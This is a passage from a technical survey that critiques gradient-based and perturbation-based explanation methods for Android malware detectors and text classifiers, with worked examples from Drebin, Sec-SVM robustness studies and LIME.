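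LAUNCHER, which marks a component that starts when the user opens the app, also appears in the Plankton app's list, with a relevance of −2.50 percent. If the same trained detector scored all three apps, the norm for the Plankton app is about 6.2 times that of the benign app. The Plankton app's top feature, a call to getNetworkOperator, then has about twice the weight of the used permission SEND_SMS, even though its relevance is only 3.00 percent and that of SEND_SMS in the benign app is 9.42 percent.

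The same effect appears in SecML's *Android Malware Detection*, a tutorial for a Python library that tests the security of machine learning models. The tutorial explains the output of a linear detector with 1,227,080 features for two apps. INTERNET has a relevance of 5.60 percent in one app and 5.83 percent in the other. The corresponding values are −3.65 and −3.80 percent for LAUNCHER, and −4.24 and −4.41 percent for the used permission VIBRATE. The norms differ by only about 4 percent, so comparing the percentages directly introduces little error.

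Shares are more useful for judging how complete an explanation is. In Melis and colleagues' explanations of the linear detector, the top ten features account for 88 percent of the total relevance in the benign app, 70 percent in the SmsWatcher app and 21 percent in the Plankton app. Ten features therefore almost fully describe the decision on the benign app but leave out most of the decision on Plankton. Daoudi and colleagues complained that raw weights do not show this without the total.

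However, an analyst cannot tell from the shares alone whether removing a feature would reverse the decision. The linear detector wrongly flagged the benign app by a margin of 0.17. SEND_SMS has 26.89 percent of the relevance, so removing it would correct the mistake if the norm were greater than 0.63. This check requires the norm, which is another reason to report it next to the percentages.

### The intercept and the zero vector

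The relevance vector also leaves out the intercept, the constant b. In a linear detector, the entries of v add up to f(x) − b rather than f(x). Suppose an app has two known strings with weights of 0.5 and −0.1, and the intercept is −0.6. With a threshold of 0, the detector labels the app as benign, because its score is 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.2. Yet the relevances are 83 and −17 percent, which look like clear evidence of malware. The intercept is the score of an app with no features, and the relevances only describe how this app's features changed the score from that value.

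A feature can also have high relevance even though nearly every app contains it. LAUNCHER occurs in 96.42 percent of benign apps and 93.56 percent of malicious ones, so its weight shifts almost every score by the same amount, much as the intercept does, and its presence hardly helps to distinguish one app from another. Yet it has the second-largest relevance in the benign app. This relevance correctly measures how much the score would change if LAUNCHER were removed, but very few real apps lack it.

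If every entry of v is zero, its norm is also zero and r is undefined. This happens when an app contains none of the detector's strings, or when the score's gradient is zero for every string it does contain. A nearly zero norm, which can occur when an app is far from all support vectors of an RBF SVM, is harder to notice because dividing by the norm hides how small v is.

Melis's *Source code for secml.explanation.c_explainer_gradient_input* multiplies the gradient by the input in a single line, labelled "Directional derivative", and returns the product v without dividing it by its norm. This leaves the user to normalize v and handle a zero norm. The SecML tutorial does the division in a separate line and does not check for a zero norm. SecML offers the raw gradient, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients as separate classes, so an analyst can compare all three on the same app. The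 integrated gradients class uses an all-zeros reference input by default.

### Three apps and two detectors

Melis and colleagues ran their experiments on 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps from Drebin's data. They counted an app as malicious if at least five scanners detected it and as benign if none did. In each of five runs, they trained on 60,000 random apps and tested on the rest. They trained Drebin's linear support vector machine, a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

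A forest has no useful gradient. Each tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, so the output moves in jumps and is flat in between. Melis and colleagues therefore trained an RBF support vector machine as a surrogate model, using the forest's decisions as labels, and explained the surrogate instead. For the three example apps, they compared it with the linear detector:

| App | Linear detector | Random forest | Surrogate |
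|---|---|---|---|
| Benign app | wrong (−0.17) | right (0.77) | right (+0.10) |
| SmsWatcher malware | right (+0.99) | wrong (0.3) | wrong (−1.43) |
| Plankton malware | right (+2.75) | right (0.9) | right (+1.32) |

The scores and probabilities match the reported decisions only if they refer to each app's true class, so that a positive score or a probability above 0.5 means the app was classified correctly. To match those decisions, the forest's values must also be probabilities between 0 and 1, although Melis and colleagues print them with percent signs. The relevances follow a different convention, in which positive values always indicate malware.

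Melis and colleagues explain the different verdicts on the benign app by saying that the linear detector treats almost all of the top features as malicious, while the forest counts several in the app's favour. The lists support this only weakly. Seven of the linear detector's top ten features are positive, compared with six for the surrogate. The sums of the signed relevances differ more, at +41 percent for the linear detector and +17 percent for the surrogate.

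Even +17 percent points towards malware, although the surrogate labels the app as benign. The features outside the app's top ten hold only 11 percent of the relevance, so if all of them were negative, the total would still be about +5 percent. The label must depend on something the relevances leave out, such as the intercept or the nonlinear part of the score.

The surrogate's list also shows that one behaviour can produce several features. Sending text messages accounts for five entries: the permission SEND_SMS, and the calls sendTextMessage and getDefault, each listed once as a restricted call and once as a suspicious call. These entries have 45 percent of the relevance. Removing the text-message function would delete all five at once, and for a nonlinear detector the combined effect need not equal the sum of the five separate estimates.

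In the SmsWatcher app, three component names, SMSActivity, SMSForwarder and SettingsActivity, each have a relevance of 9.72 percent in the linear detector. Melis and colleagues call them a signature of the malware family. The values are identical because the weight vector of a linear support vector machine is a weighted sum of its support vectors, so strings that always occur together in training get the same weight.

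The three names in this signature occur in only 0.04 percent of malicious apps, or two apps if the percentage refers to the whole collection, and one of the two is the app under examination. In that case, 29 percent of the explanation comes from features the detector learned from a single training example. The detector recognised a close copy, and this method is useful against repackaged malware but would fail as soon as the malware's author renamed the components.

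A feature that is more common in malware can still have negative relevance. The permission RECEIVE_SMS is present in 38.36 percent of malicious apps and only 2.43 percent of benign ones, yet its relevance for this app is −4.82 percent in the linear detector and −8.02 percent in the surrogate. A weight measures the effect of a feature while the others stay fixed. The app also has SEND_SMS and the intent SMS_RECEIVED, both with positive relevance, and a negative weight on RECEIVE_SMS can compensate for overlap among the three. Removing only RECEIVE_SMS would raise the detector's malware score for the app.

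The surrogate's explanations differ from app to app in a way that a linear detector's cannot. Relevance falls from the benign app to the SmsWatcher app by a factor of 1.84 for SEND_SMS, 1.35 for LAUNCHER and 2.87 for READ_CONTACTS. A change in the norm alone would have reduced all three by the same factor, so the derivatives must have changed relative to one another.

Both detectors correctly flag the Plankton app as malware, which Melis and colleagues attribute to patterns of HTTP communication and related actions. The top ten features do not show this clearly, as they account for only 21 percent of the relevance in the linear detector and 18 percent in the surrogate. Their positive and negative values also nearly cancel, with signed sums of +0.1 and −3.1 percent respectively. The surrogate's top ten features therefore count slightly towards benign overall, even though it flags the app as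 malware.

The evidence against the app must be spread over many small contributions. In the linear detector, no feature outside the top ten can exceed 1.52 percent, so at least 52 more features must share the remaining 79 percent. One string in the list, a component of the software kit com.apperhand, occurs in 0.00 percent of benign apps and 10.95 percent of malicious ones. Plankton makes up about 11 percent of the malware in Drebin's original data, so the string probably comes close to identifying the family by itself. Even so, its relevance is only 1.70 percent, less than that of LAUNCHER. When a family has many typical strings that occur together, support vector machines tend to spread the weight across them, so each string gets little.

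### Does the surrogate explain the forest?

On test apps, the surrogate agreed with the forest more than 99 percent of the time. High agreement is easy to reach here because malware makes up only 4.4 percent of the data. A model that called every app benign would be right for 95.6 percent of them and would agree with an accurate forest about as often. Each test set contains 66,944 apps, of which roughly 2,960 are malicious. A disagreement rate of just under 1 percent allows up to 669 conflicting decisions, equal to almost a quarter of the malware. Agreement on the apps that the forest flags would be more informative.

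Even perfect agreement on labels would not guarantee similar explanations. Melis and colleagues cite theoretical results suggesting that nonlinear support vector machines can approximate random forests well, but acknowledge that how the choice of surrogate affects the explanations still needs study.

Research on drug molecules gives reason for doubt. Mastropietro and colleagues trained an RBF support vector machine and a random forest to recognise molecules that bind to a particular receptor, describing each molecule by 5,487 binary features. The models were 93 and 92 percent accurate, respectively. The researchers then computed Shapley values, which measure a feature's average effect on the output over all combinations of the other features. For the same molecules, the median correlation between the two models' Shapley values was −0.04, so the models seemed to rely on different features.

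This experiment tests the surrogate only indirectly, because the support vector machine was trained on the true labels, whereas a surrogate is trained on the forest's decisions. The Shapley values were also in log odds for one model and probabilities for the other, which limits how closely they could correlate. Still, the experiment shows that two accurate models of these kinds can produce their predictions in different ways.

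One difference between the models is how much absent features affect their predictions. For molecules that the forest correctly classified as inactive, absent features lowered the predicted probability by 0.40 in total, while present ones changed it by only 0.018. In the support vector machine, absent features had almost no effect on the predictions for such molecules. Siemers and Bajorath (2023) found something similar in *Differences in learning characteristics between support vector machine and random forest models*, using a different kernel and two kinds of model that made nearly identical predictions. Absent features were about as important as present ones for their forests but contributed little or nothing to their support vector machines' correct predictions.

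If malware forests behave the same way, a forest may classify an app as benign largely because the app lacks the text-message permission and the usual suspicious calls. An RBF surrogate might give the same label based on other features. Even if it used the same features in exactly the same way as the forest, gradient-times-input would still assign zero to every feature the app lacks. The method is therefore better suited to explaining why a forest flagged an app than why it cleared one.

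An analyst can also test the effect of removing features without the surrogate, by setting each present feature to zero in turn and rerunning the forest. This is practical because sparse inputs have few features to remove. An average app in AndroTruth would need about a hundred extra predictions. The results would describe the forest itself, but removing one feature at a time could hide the influence of redundant strings.

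## Malware detectors compared: averaged relevance, deletion tests and resistance to tampering

A relevance vector explains a detector's decision on one app. An analyst needs a summary over many apps to see what a detector has learned in general or to choose between two detectors. In 2018, Melis and colleagues produced such summaries by averaging relevance vectors. Two years later, they tested whether the spread of relevance within an app predicts how well a detector resists tampering. Other researchers have compared explanation methods by deleting the top-ranked features and rerunning the detector.

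### Averaging relevance over many apps

Melis and colleagues averaged the relevance vectors r within 17 groups of apps, keeping the signs, and ranked the features by the absolute value of the average. The groups were the benign apps, all malware, and the 15 largest malware families, from FakeInstaller with 901 apps to GoldDream with 67. The top five features of each group made a combined list of 44 distinct features. Melis and colleagues also averaged the results over each of Drebin's eight feature sets.

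Requested permissions and suspicious API calls stood out in malware. Malware families differed in how they communicate (for example, by text message or over the web), what information they collect, and which component names and network addresses they use.

The result for whole feature sets may partly reflect the sizes of the sets. If the average runs over every feature in a set, a set with hundreds of thousands of component names will have an average near zero, because almost all of them are absent from any given app. One of those names could still identify a malware family. Permissions form a much smaller set, so the same total relevance gives them a much higher average. Summing the relevance in each set instead of averaging it would avoid this.

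Averaging also hides features that matter for only a few apps, as Melis and colleagues acknowledge. The component names in their SmsWatcher example each had 9.72 percent of the relevance but occurred in about two apps, so each averages 0.003 percent over all 5,615 malicious apps. Even a string with 30 percent of the relevance in every GoldDream app would average only 0.36 percent if no other malware contained it, compared with 4.8 percent for the same string in FakeInstaller. The four largest families make up 49 percent of the malware, so the malware average largely describes them. Averaging each family separately helps, but a quarter of the malicious apps belong to none of the 15 families.

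With a nonlinear detector, positive and negative relevances can also cancel in the average. A feature with a relevance of +10 percent in half the apps and −10 percent in the other half averages zero, although it matters in all of them. This cannot happen with a linear detector, because a feature's weight has the same sign in every app.

The averages were similar for the linear detector, the RBF machine and the random forest. Melis and colleagues concluded that the three had learned similar patterns and that tampering designed for one would probably work on the others. But the forest's averages came from its surrogate, another RBF machine trained on nearly the same labels, so those two profiles would have been similar in any case. The averages also hide differences between the detectors. In one app, the linear detector gave the three SmsWatcher component names 29 percent of the relevance,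 while the forest's surrogate did not treat them as suspicious.

### Averaging v or r

The ranking can depend on whether the analyst averages gradient-times-input, v, or the relevance vector, r. Suppose a linear detector scores a family of two apps. App P contains SEND_SMS and INTERNET. App Q contains INTERNET and three strings that P lacks, each with a weight of 1.2. The norm of v is 1 for P and 4 for Q.

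| String | Weight | Relevance in P | Relevance in Q | Average of v | Average of r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEND_SMS | 0.6 | 60% | 0% | 0.3 | 30% |
| INTERNET | 0.4 | 40% | 10% | 0.4 | 25% |
| Each of Q's other strings | 1.2 | 0% | 30% | 0.6 | 15% |

The two averages rank the strings in opposite orders. Averaging r gives both apps the same influence, while averaging v gives Q more influence because its weights add up to more. In the 2018 example, the norm for the Plankton app was about 6.2 times that of the benign app, so the choice of average can matter a lot in practice.

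For a linear detector, the average of v for string j is pⱼwⱼ, where pⱼ is the fraction of apps in the group that contain the string. A string with a modest weight can therefore rank high if nearly every app has it, as with LAUNCHER. The average of r is

pⱼwⱼ × (average of 1/‖v‖₁ over the apps that contain j),

which favours strings found mainly in apps with small norms. An analyst who wants to know how much a string moves the scores in a family should average v, and one who wants to know what a typical explanation looks like should average r. Listing pⱼ next to the average over only those apps that contain the string would show rare but decisive strings in either case.

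### Limiting the weight of each feature

In 2018, Melis and colleagues found that all the detectors concentrated relevance on a few features in each decision. They considered this a weakness because someone who can manipulate those features may be able to change the decision.

An existing linear detector, Sec-SVM, addresses the weakness by spreading its weights more evenly across features. It is trained like an ordinary linear support vector machine, except that every weight must stay between a lower and an upper limit, typically −0.25 and 0.25. With those limits, adding one string can lower the score by at most 0.25, so an app with a score of 2 needs at least eight additions to reach a threshold of 0.

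Melis and colleagues compared Sec-SVM with an ordinary linear support vector machine, one with an RBF kernel, logistic regression and ridge regression. They considered only attacks that add features, since removing parts of a malicious app can easily break it. Sec-SVM detected slightly less malware under normal conditions, but an attacker had to add more than 20 features on average to mislead it.

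Testing a detector this way requires a separate search for harmful additions to each app, which can take thousands of evaluations. Gradient-times-input needs one gradient per app. If detectors with evenly spread relevance were reliably more resistant to additions, developers could use it to screen detectors with less computation.

### Two measures of evenness

To measure how evenly relevance is spread, Melis and colleagues sort the m largest absolute relevances in descending order. Let F(k) be the share of their total held by the first k. The first measure is

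E₁ = 2/(m − 1) · [m − F(1) − F(2) − … − F(m)].

It is 1 if all m relevances are equal in size and 0 if only one of them differs from zero. The second measure compares the sum of the absolute relevances with the largest one:

E₂ = ‖r‖₁ / (m · maxᵢ|rᵢ|).

E₂ is the average absolute relevance divided by the largest absolute relevance. For three features with relevances of 50, 30 and 20 percent, F takes the values 0.5, 0.8 and 1. With m = 3, E₁ is 0.70 and E₂ is 0.67.

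The researchers also reduced robustness to a single number. For each limit ε on the number of additions, they searched for the most damaging additions and computed the detector's loss ℓᵢ on each altered app. They then averaged e^(−ℓᵢ) over the apps and over different values of ε. This term is 1 when the loss is 0 and approaches 0 as the detector becomes confidently wrong.

They used Drebin's collection and a newer one, Tesseract, which has 116,993 benign and 12,735 malicious apps from 2014 to 2016. Tesseract's malware is harder to recognise. Typically, 4 to 10 antivirus scanners flagged each malicious app, compared with 30 to 35 for Drebin's.

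### Correlations with robustness

The table gives the Pearson correlation between an app's robustness and E₁, computed from gradient-times-input, for the four linear detectors. Integrated gradients gives the same values because it equals gradient-times-input when the score is linear and the reference input is all zeros.

| Detector | Drebin | Tesseract |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.40 |
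| Ridge regression | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Sec-SVM | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The raw gradient's correlation is undefined for these detectors because its entries are the same weights for every app. Its evenness therefore has a standard deviation of zero, and calculating a correlation requires dividing by that standard deviation.

For the RBF machine, the raw gradient does vary. The correlation between its E₁ and robustness was 0.04 on Drebin and −0.78 on Tesseract. On Drebin, the correlation was 0.80 for gradient-times-input and 0.89 for integrated gradients. On Tesseract, it was 0.88 for integrated gradients and 0.66 for gradient-times-input with E₂ as the measure.

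Melis and colleagues conclude that the raw gradient gives no reliable information about robustness. The value of 0.04 on Drebin slightly overstates their case, because the Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings, was 0.41. But on Tesseract the Spearman correlation was −0.64, and a measure whose correlation with robustness changes sign between collections is not much use for choosing a detector.

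The results for gradient-times-input also vary more than their summary suggests. They give p-values below 0.01 for every detector on Tesseract, but ridge regression's correlation of 0.18 has a p-value listed only as below 0.1. The sample also seems smaller than the 1,000 apps they analysed, because a correlation of 0.04 with a p-value of 0.709 fits about 100 apps, the number in their plots.

They also compared evenness with each detector's average detection rate under 1 to 50 additions and again found a connection. This comparison is closer to the developer's problem of choosing between detectors, but it covers only five kinds. One of them, Sec-SVM, was built to spread its weights and to resist additions, so it could account for much of the connection.

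### Additions depend on absent features

Gradient-times-input multiplies the derivative for each absent feature by zero, which discards the estimate of what adding that feature would do. It is therefore odd that the method predicts resistance to added features.

In a linear detector, the app's original score probably explains why malware with evenly spread relevance resists tampering better. An average app lacks nearly all of the half million strings, so the strings that would lower the score most are almost the same for every app. Some apps therefore withstand more added strings than others mainly because they start with a higher score. Malware with many moderately incriminating strings tends to have both a high score and evenly spread relevance.

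Evenness can also mislead because it ignores signs. The vectors v = (1, 1, 1, 1) and v = (1, 1, −1, −1) are both perfectly even, but the present features raise the first app's score by 4 and leave the second's unchanged. The second app is much easier to push below the threshold.

A developer with a linear detector can calculate the smallest number of additions needed to evade detection from the app's score and the negative weights of the strings it lacks, so there is no need to use evenness as a substitute. These weights are part of the raw gradient, which the researchers also used to search for harmful additions. The gradient is therefore relevant to additions, and the weak correlations show only that evenness summarises it badly.

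The derivatives of a nonlinear detector change with every addition, so this shortcut is not available. An indicator that takes little computation would be more valuable here, and the correlations for the RBF machine were among the highest.

### Evenness and the number of features

Melis and colleagues set m = 1,000 for all apps, so both measures depend on how many features an app has. If an app has s features with equal relevance and all other entries are zero, E₁ is (s − 1)/(m − 1) and E₂ is s/m. An app with 43 features could not exceed 4.3 percent on either measure, however evenly the detector spread relevance across them, while an app with 205 features could reach 20.5 percent.

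Their two worked examples, a FakeInstaller app and a Plankton app, have much higher values than this allows. Since the relevances add up to 100 percent, E₂ is 1 divided by m times the largest relevance, so the printed numbers reveal which m produced them:

| App and detector | Largest relevance | E₂ | Implied m | E₁ | E₁ if m were 1,000 | Additions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeInstaller, RBF | 10.35% | 22.47% | 43 | 46.24% | 1.9% | fewer than 31 |
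| FakeInstaller, Sec-SVM | 3.51% | 66.24% | 43 | 73.04% | 3.1% | 31 |
| Plankton, RBF | 1.89% | 25.84% | 205 | 60.74% | 12.4% | 31 |
| Plankton, Sec-SVM | 0.93% | 52.70% | 205 | 63.14% | 12.9% | 39 |

The implied m is the same for both detectors on the same app, so m was presumably the number of features in that app. The correlations may be based on this definition or the stated one.

Within each app, the detector with the more even explanation needs more additions whichever m is used, but the choice of m affects comparisons between apps. By the printed values, Sec-SVM's explanation is more even for FakeInstaller than for Plankton (73 against 63 percent), yet FakeInstaller needs fewer additions. With m = 1,000, the order of E₁ is consistent with the number of additions in all four cases. Four cases are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that the number of features in an app is part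 of what predicts robustness. Repeating the correlations among apps with similar numbers of features would separate this effect from that of evenness.

Spreading relevance more evenly also makes explanations longer, so a detector that is harder to mislead may be harder to explain with a short list. For the FakeInstaller app, the top ten features account for 62 percent of the relevance in the RBF SVM but only 34 percent in Sec-SVM. Four features tie for first in Sec-SVM's list at 3.51 percent each, probably because their weights have all reached the upper limit, so their order is meaningless. For the Plankton app, Sec-SVM's top ten account for at most 9.3 percent.

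### Deleting the top-ranked features

A deletion test removes the features an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the classifier's score falls. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, applied one to Drebin+, a neural network with two hidden layers of 200 units that takes Drebin's features as input. They set the top k features to 0, recorded the network's score for the class it had originally chosen, and repeated this for increasing k. If the explanation is good, the score falls quickly, so a smaller area under the curve of score against k is better.

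Deleting an absent feature changes nothing, because its value is already 0. In the earlier toy detector with six features, the raw gradient ranks RECEIVE_SMS and CAMERA first, but the app has neither. Deleting both leaves the score at 0.3125. The score drops to −0.125 only after the third deletion, SEND_SMS, which gradient-times-input ranks first. On a real app with half a million absent strings, the raw gradient could rank hundreds of them first, and deleting them would have no effect. The test would correctly show that the raw gradient is a poor guide to the effect of removing features, but it wouldn't measure how well the gradient estimates the effect of adding them.

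The results for Drebin+ do not show such a failure:

| Method | Area under the deletion curve | Overlap of top ten between runs | Seconds per app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.446 | 100% | 0.11 |
| "Gradients" | 0.472 | 100% | 0.008 |
| LRP | 0.474 | 100% | 0.008 |
| LIME | 0.580 | 48% | 0.03 |
| LEMNA | 0.656 | 42% | 4.6 |
| SHAP | 0.891 | 26% | 9.1 |

LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) passes the score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs. SHAP estimates Shapley values, and LEMNA fits a mixture of linear models. Like LIME, both work from randomly altered copies of the input.

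Warnecke and colleagues define "Gradients" as the partial derivative, without multiplying by the input. However, they appear to have ranked only the features present in each app, judging by their measure of how concise an explanation is. They scale the relevances to between −1 and 1, compute the fraction within t of zero, and take the area under this curve as t goes from 0 to 1. Apart from rounding, that area is 1 minus the average absolute scaled relevance. LRP gives absent features a relevance of zero, so with all features included, its area on Drebin+ would be almost exactly 1, but they report 0.846.

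Ranking only the present 0/1 features by their gradients amounts to gradient-times-input, so the "Gradients" results on Drebin+ probably apply to that method. They are nearly identical to the LRP results, as expected, since Ancona and colleagues showed that this form of LRP essentially equals gradient-times-input in networks of rectified linear units. The results for "Gradients" and LRP differ widely on two other systems, whose inputs are instruction or code sequences instead of 0/1 flags. On one that takes Android bytecode as input, the deletion areas are 0.858 for "Gradients" and 0.504 for LRP.

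The measure of conciseness is closely related to evenness. If the scaling divides by the largest absolute relevance and m is the number of features counted, the area equals 1 − E₂. Warnecke and colleagues want a large area so that analysts can read the explanations, while Melis and colleagues want a high E₂, and therefore a small area, so that the detector is hard to mislead.

### Benign apps and surrogates

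The methods based on altered copies had particular trouble with benign apps. Setting features to 0 can make a malicious app look benign by removing the incriminating ones, but it rarely makes a benign app look malicious. For about two thirds of the Drebin+ apps, fewer than 5 percent of the altered copies changed class. With so few changes to learn from, SHAP gave one benign app an explanation of all zeros.

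A deletion test has a similar limitation. If a detector classifies an app as benign mainly because of features the app lacks, removing the features it has will hardly change the decision, so even a perfect ranking will produce a flat curve.

Warnecke and colleagues got informative explanations for malware. Features such as SEND_SMS, READ_PHONE_STATE and the call getSimCountryIso consistently ranked high and fit what this malware does. For several benign apps, the main features were the touchscreen, LAUNCHER and INTERNET, which are common in both malware and benign apps and which the researchers consider an artifact of the data.

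They also tested surrogates more directly than the 2018 study had. They trained new networks with one, two or three hidden layers on Drebin+'s predictions and compared LRP's top ten features across the networks. A surrogate shared about seven of the ten with the original network, and the surrogates shared about 8.5 with one another. For a PDF malware detector, the overlap was only about 55 percent. An RBF machine imitating a random forest could well do worse, since these surrogates were neural networks imitating another neural network.

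### What counts as a faithful explanation

Deletion tests come in two forms, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the prediction when the top features are removed. Sufficiency is the drop when only the top features are kept, so a small value is good. The two can disagree completely. Suppose a detector scores an app as max(x₁, x₂), so that either of two suspicious calls is enough for a score of 1, and the app contains both. An explanation that lists only the first call fails on comprehensiveness, because removing that call leaves the score at 1, but is perfect on sufficiency, because that call alone also gives a score of 1. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reports that established criteria rank the same pair of explanations differently.

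Redundancy of this kind complicates a result in *HYDRA* (2026), which compares two graph neural networks for detecting Android malware. The first learned only from older data, while the second adapts as malware changes. Removing the parts that the explanation marked as important lowered the first network's prediction by 0.064 on average and the second's by 0.221. For FakeInstaller, the drops were 0.205 and 0.442. *HYDRA* takes the first network's low average as a sign that it relies on spurious correlations. But the test alone can't rule out that the network spreads its decision over many valid clues, or that the explanation marked the wrong parts.

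The result of a deletion test also depends on the value that replaces the deleted feature. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) replaces top-ranked features with their average values and notes that the resulting score depends on this procedure as well as on the ranking. In Drebin's data, LAUNCHER occurs in about 96 percent of apps, so its average is 0.96. Replacing a 1 with 0.96 changes a linear score by only 4 percent of LAUNCHER's weight, while replacing it with 0 changes the score by the full weight. LAUNCHER had the second-largest relevance in the 2018 study's benign app, a ranking that deletion to zero would confirm and replacement by the average would contradict. Replacement by the average measures what is unusual about an app, while gradient-times-input measures contributions relative to an app with no features.

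Another common test replaces random subsets of features and correlates the change in the output with the sum of the relevances in each subset. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) uses it for alerts about network attacks. The test would work badly on Drebin's vectors. With 48 present features among 545,000, a random subset of 100 contains no present feature about 99 percent of the time, and setting such a subset to zero does not change the output. Drawing the subsets only from the present features would fix this.

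Even exact Shapley values depend on how one represents missing features. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) examined six accurate detectors of Windows malware and found strong dependence between groups of features. In two of the three data sets, the groups were largely redundant, which distorts the version of SHAP that fills in missing features according to the ones that remain. In the third, the groups were informative mainly in combination, which distorts the version that fills in missing features independently. The attributions depended more on the choice of version than on the malware's behaviour. Gradient-times-input always sets missing features to zero, so it doesn't require choosing a distribution for them, but it too treats redundant features one at a time.

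Explanations can also be tested without deletion, by comparing them with code that experts have marked as malicious. *Explainable Android Malware Detection and Malicious Code Localization Using Graph Attention* (2025) does this for individual methods in the code of both artificial and real malware. As with the toxicophores, a mismatch could mean that the explanation is wrong or that the detector recognised the app by something harmless, such as a component name.

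*SoK* (Bhusal, Shin and colleagues, 2023) combined numerical tests with interviews of security experts. It compared nine explanation methods, including the raw gradient and gradient-times-input, on system logs, malware and manipulated images. Methods that work backwards through the network, such as integrated gradients, identified relevant features better than LIME and SHAP, which is consistent with the Drebin+ results. However, the methods often disagreed about which features mattered, and some did well on numerical tests while giving high importance to irrelevant features. The experts found the explanations hard to use and often inconsistent with what they knew about the attacks.

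## Text: counted words and word embeddings

Whether a text is a sparse input depends on how the classifier represents it. Some classifiers count words, so a document's input has a zero for every vocabulary word the document lacks. Neural networks usually convert each word into a dense vector, which has hardly any zeros. Gradient-times-input works well on word counts, but its results on dense vectors are mixed.

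### A review as a vector of word counts

A bag-of-words vector has one entry for each word in the vocabulary and ignores word order. In *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) trained a linear support vector machine on such vectors to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics. Their vocabulary has 70,631 words, and they cut posts off after 400 words, so at least 99.4 percent of the entries in each vector are zero.

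Suppose a linear model scores film reviews, has an intercept of 0, and calls a review favourable if its score is positive. One review reads "Gorgeous film, but slow, slow, slow." The table lists its four distinct words and three others from the vocabulary. Because the model is linear, each word's weight is also the derivative of the score with respect to that word's count.

| Word | Count | Weight | Gradient-times-input | Relevance |
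|---|---|---|---|---|
| awful | 0 | −2.8 | 0 | 0% |
| masterpiece | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0% |
| boring | 0 | −2.0 | 0 | 0% |
| gorgeous | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% |
| slow | 3 | −0.4 | −1.2 | −40% |
| but | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −7% |
| film | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3% |

The score is 0.2, so the model narrowly classifies the review as favourable. The three words with the largest derivatives do not occur in the review, and with a full vocabulary, hundreds of such words could rank above "gorgeous". Gradient-times-input gives them zero relevance because their counts are zero. It also accounts for repetition. The weight of "slow" is small, but the word occurs three times, and removing all three copies would raise the score by 1.2.

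Arras and colleagues explain their linear classifier in almost the same way. They multiply each weight by the word's entry, but also divide the intercept, which gradient-times-input leaves out, equally among the words in the post. This makes the relevances add up to the score, though it can change the sign of a small relevance. If the film model had an intercept of −0.8, each of the review's four words would receive −0.2, and the relevance of "film" would go from +0.1 to −0.1 despite its positive weight.

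They also replace plain counts with TFIDF weights, which multiply a word's frequency by a factor that is larger for words found in fewer documents, and then scale each vector to length 1. Because of the scaling, removing one word changes the entries of all the others. In the film review, scaling the counts to length 1 gives "slow" a product of −0.35, so removing it should raise the score by 0.35, from 0.06 to 0.41. The score actually rises to 0.81 because the remaining three entries grow. Even for a linear classifier, the estimate is exact only if the other entries stay fixed.

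The explanations showed that the newsgroup classifier relied on some odd words. The word "she" was the 20th most relevant word for medicine because one post contained it 18 times. Several names ranked high for space, including "nicho", which occurred in only nine training posts, all of them about space. Arras and colleagues see this as a flaw in the classifier. The product of gradient and input correctly marked these words as relevant, since they did raise the scores.

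### How LIME explains a text

LIME also explains a decision with a linear model, but it finds the coefficients by removing words instead of differentiating. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin designed it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) to work with any classifier, including those without a usable gradient. To explain a document, LIME creates thousands of shortened copies, each keeping a random number of randomly chosen words. The classifier scores every copy, and LIME gives more weight to copies that are more similar to the original. It then selects up to K words and fits a linear model that predicts the scores from which of these words are present, and the fitted coefficients serve as the explanation.

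The copies LIME makes contain only words from the original document, so it has no data on the effect of absent words and cannot include them in the explanation. The 2018 malware study claims that local linear approximations tend to highlight absent features. This is true of the raw gradient but not of LIME as Ribeiro and colleagues apply it to text. A version of LIME that also added words to the copies could highlight absent ones.

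LIME can still include an absence in its explanation if the absence is its own feature. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the explanation lists "no fatigue" as evidence against flu. A bag of words has no separate feature for a word's absence.

For the film review, LIME and gradient-times-input agree exactly. Dropping "slow" removes all three occurrences and changes the score by 1.2, whichever other words remain. A linear model fitted to enough altered copies of the review therefore has coefficients equal to the values in the table's product column, as long as K is at least 4.

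The two methods can differ for nonlinear classifiers. In the earlier example with a score of max(x₁, x₂), removing either suspicious call alone doesn't change the score, but some of LIME's copies lack both calls, so LIME gives both of them credit. Ribeiro and colleagues also found, when explaining decision trees trained on reviews, that removing a single word often had no effect on the prediction.

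Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on reviews of books and DVDs. Their classifiers were logistic regression and decision trees that used at most ten words per review, so they knew which words mattered. With 15,000 altered copies of each review, LIME's ten-word explanations contained over 90 percent of these words on average. Baehrens and colleagues' method, which takes the gradient of a Parzen window surrogate, found far fewer. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the surrogate approximated the classifiers poorly because there were so many features.

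Absent words probably also lowered the gradient's recall. Its list held the ten words with the largest absolute derivatives, whether or not the review contained them. LIME can select only words that are present, so its recall of over 90 percent implies that nearly all the words that mattered were in the reviews. Each absent word on the gradient's list would have wasted one of the ten places.

Explanations of this kind can reveal serious faults in a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine with an RBF kernel to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was 94 percent accurate on test posts. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the post headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training posts, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. On web pages about the same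 subjects, the classifier was only 57.3 percent accurate. Removing many of these words by hand raised accuracy on the web pages to 69.0 percent but lowered it on the original test posts to 88.6 percent.

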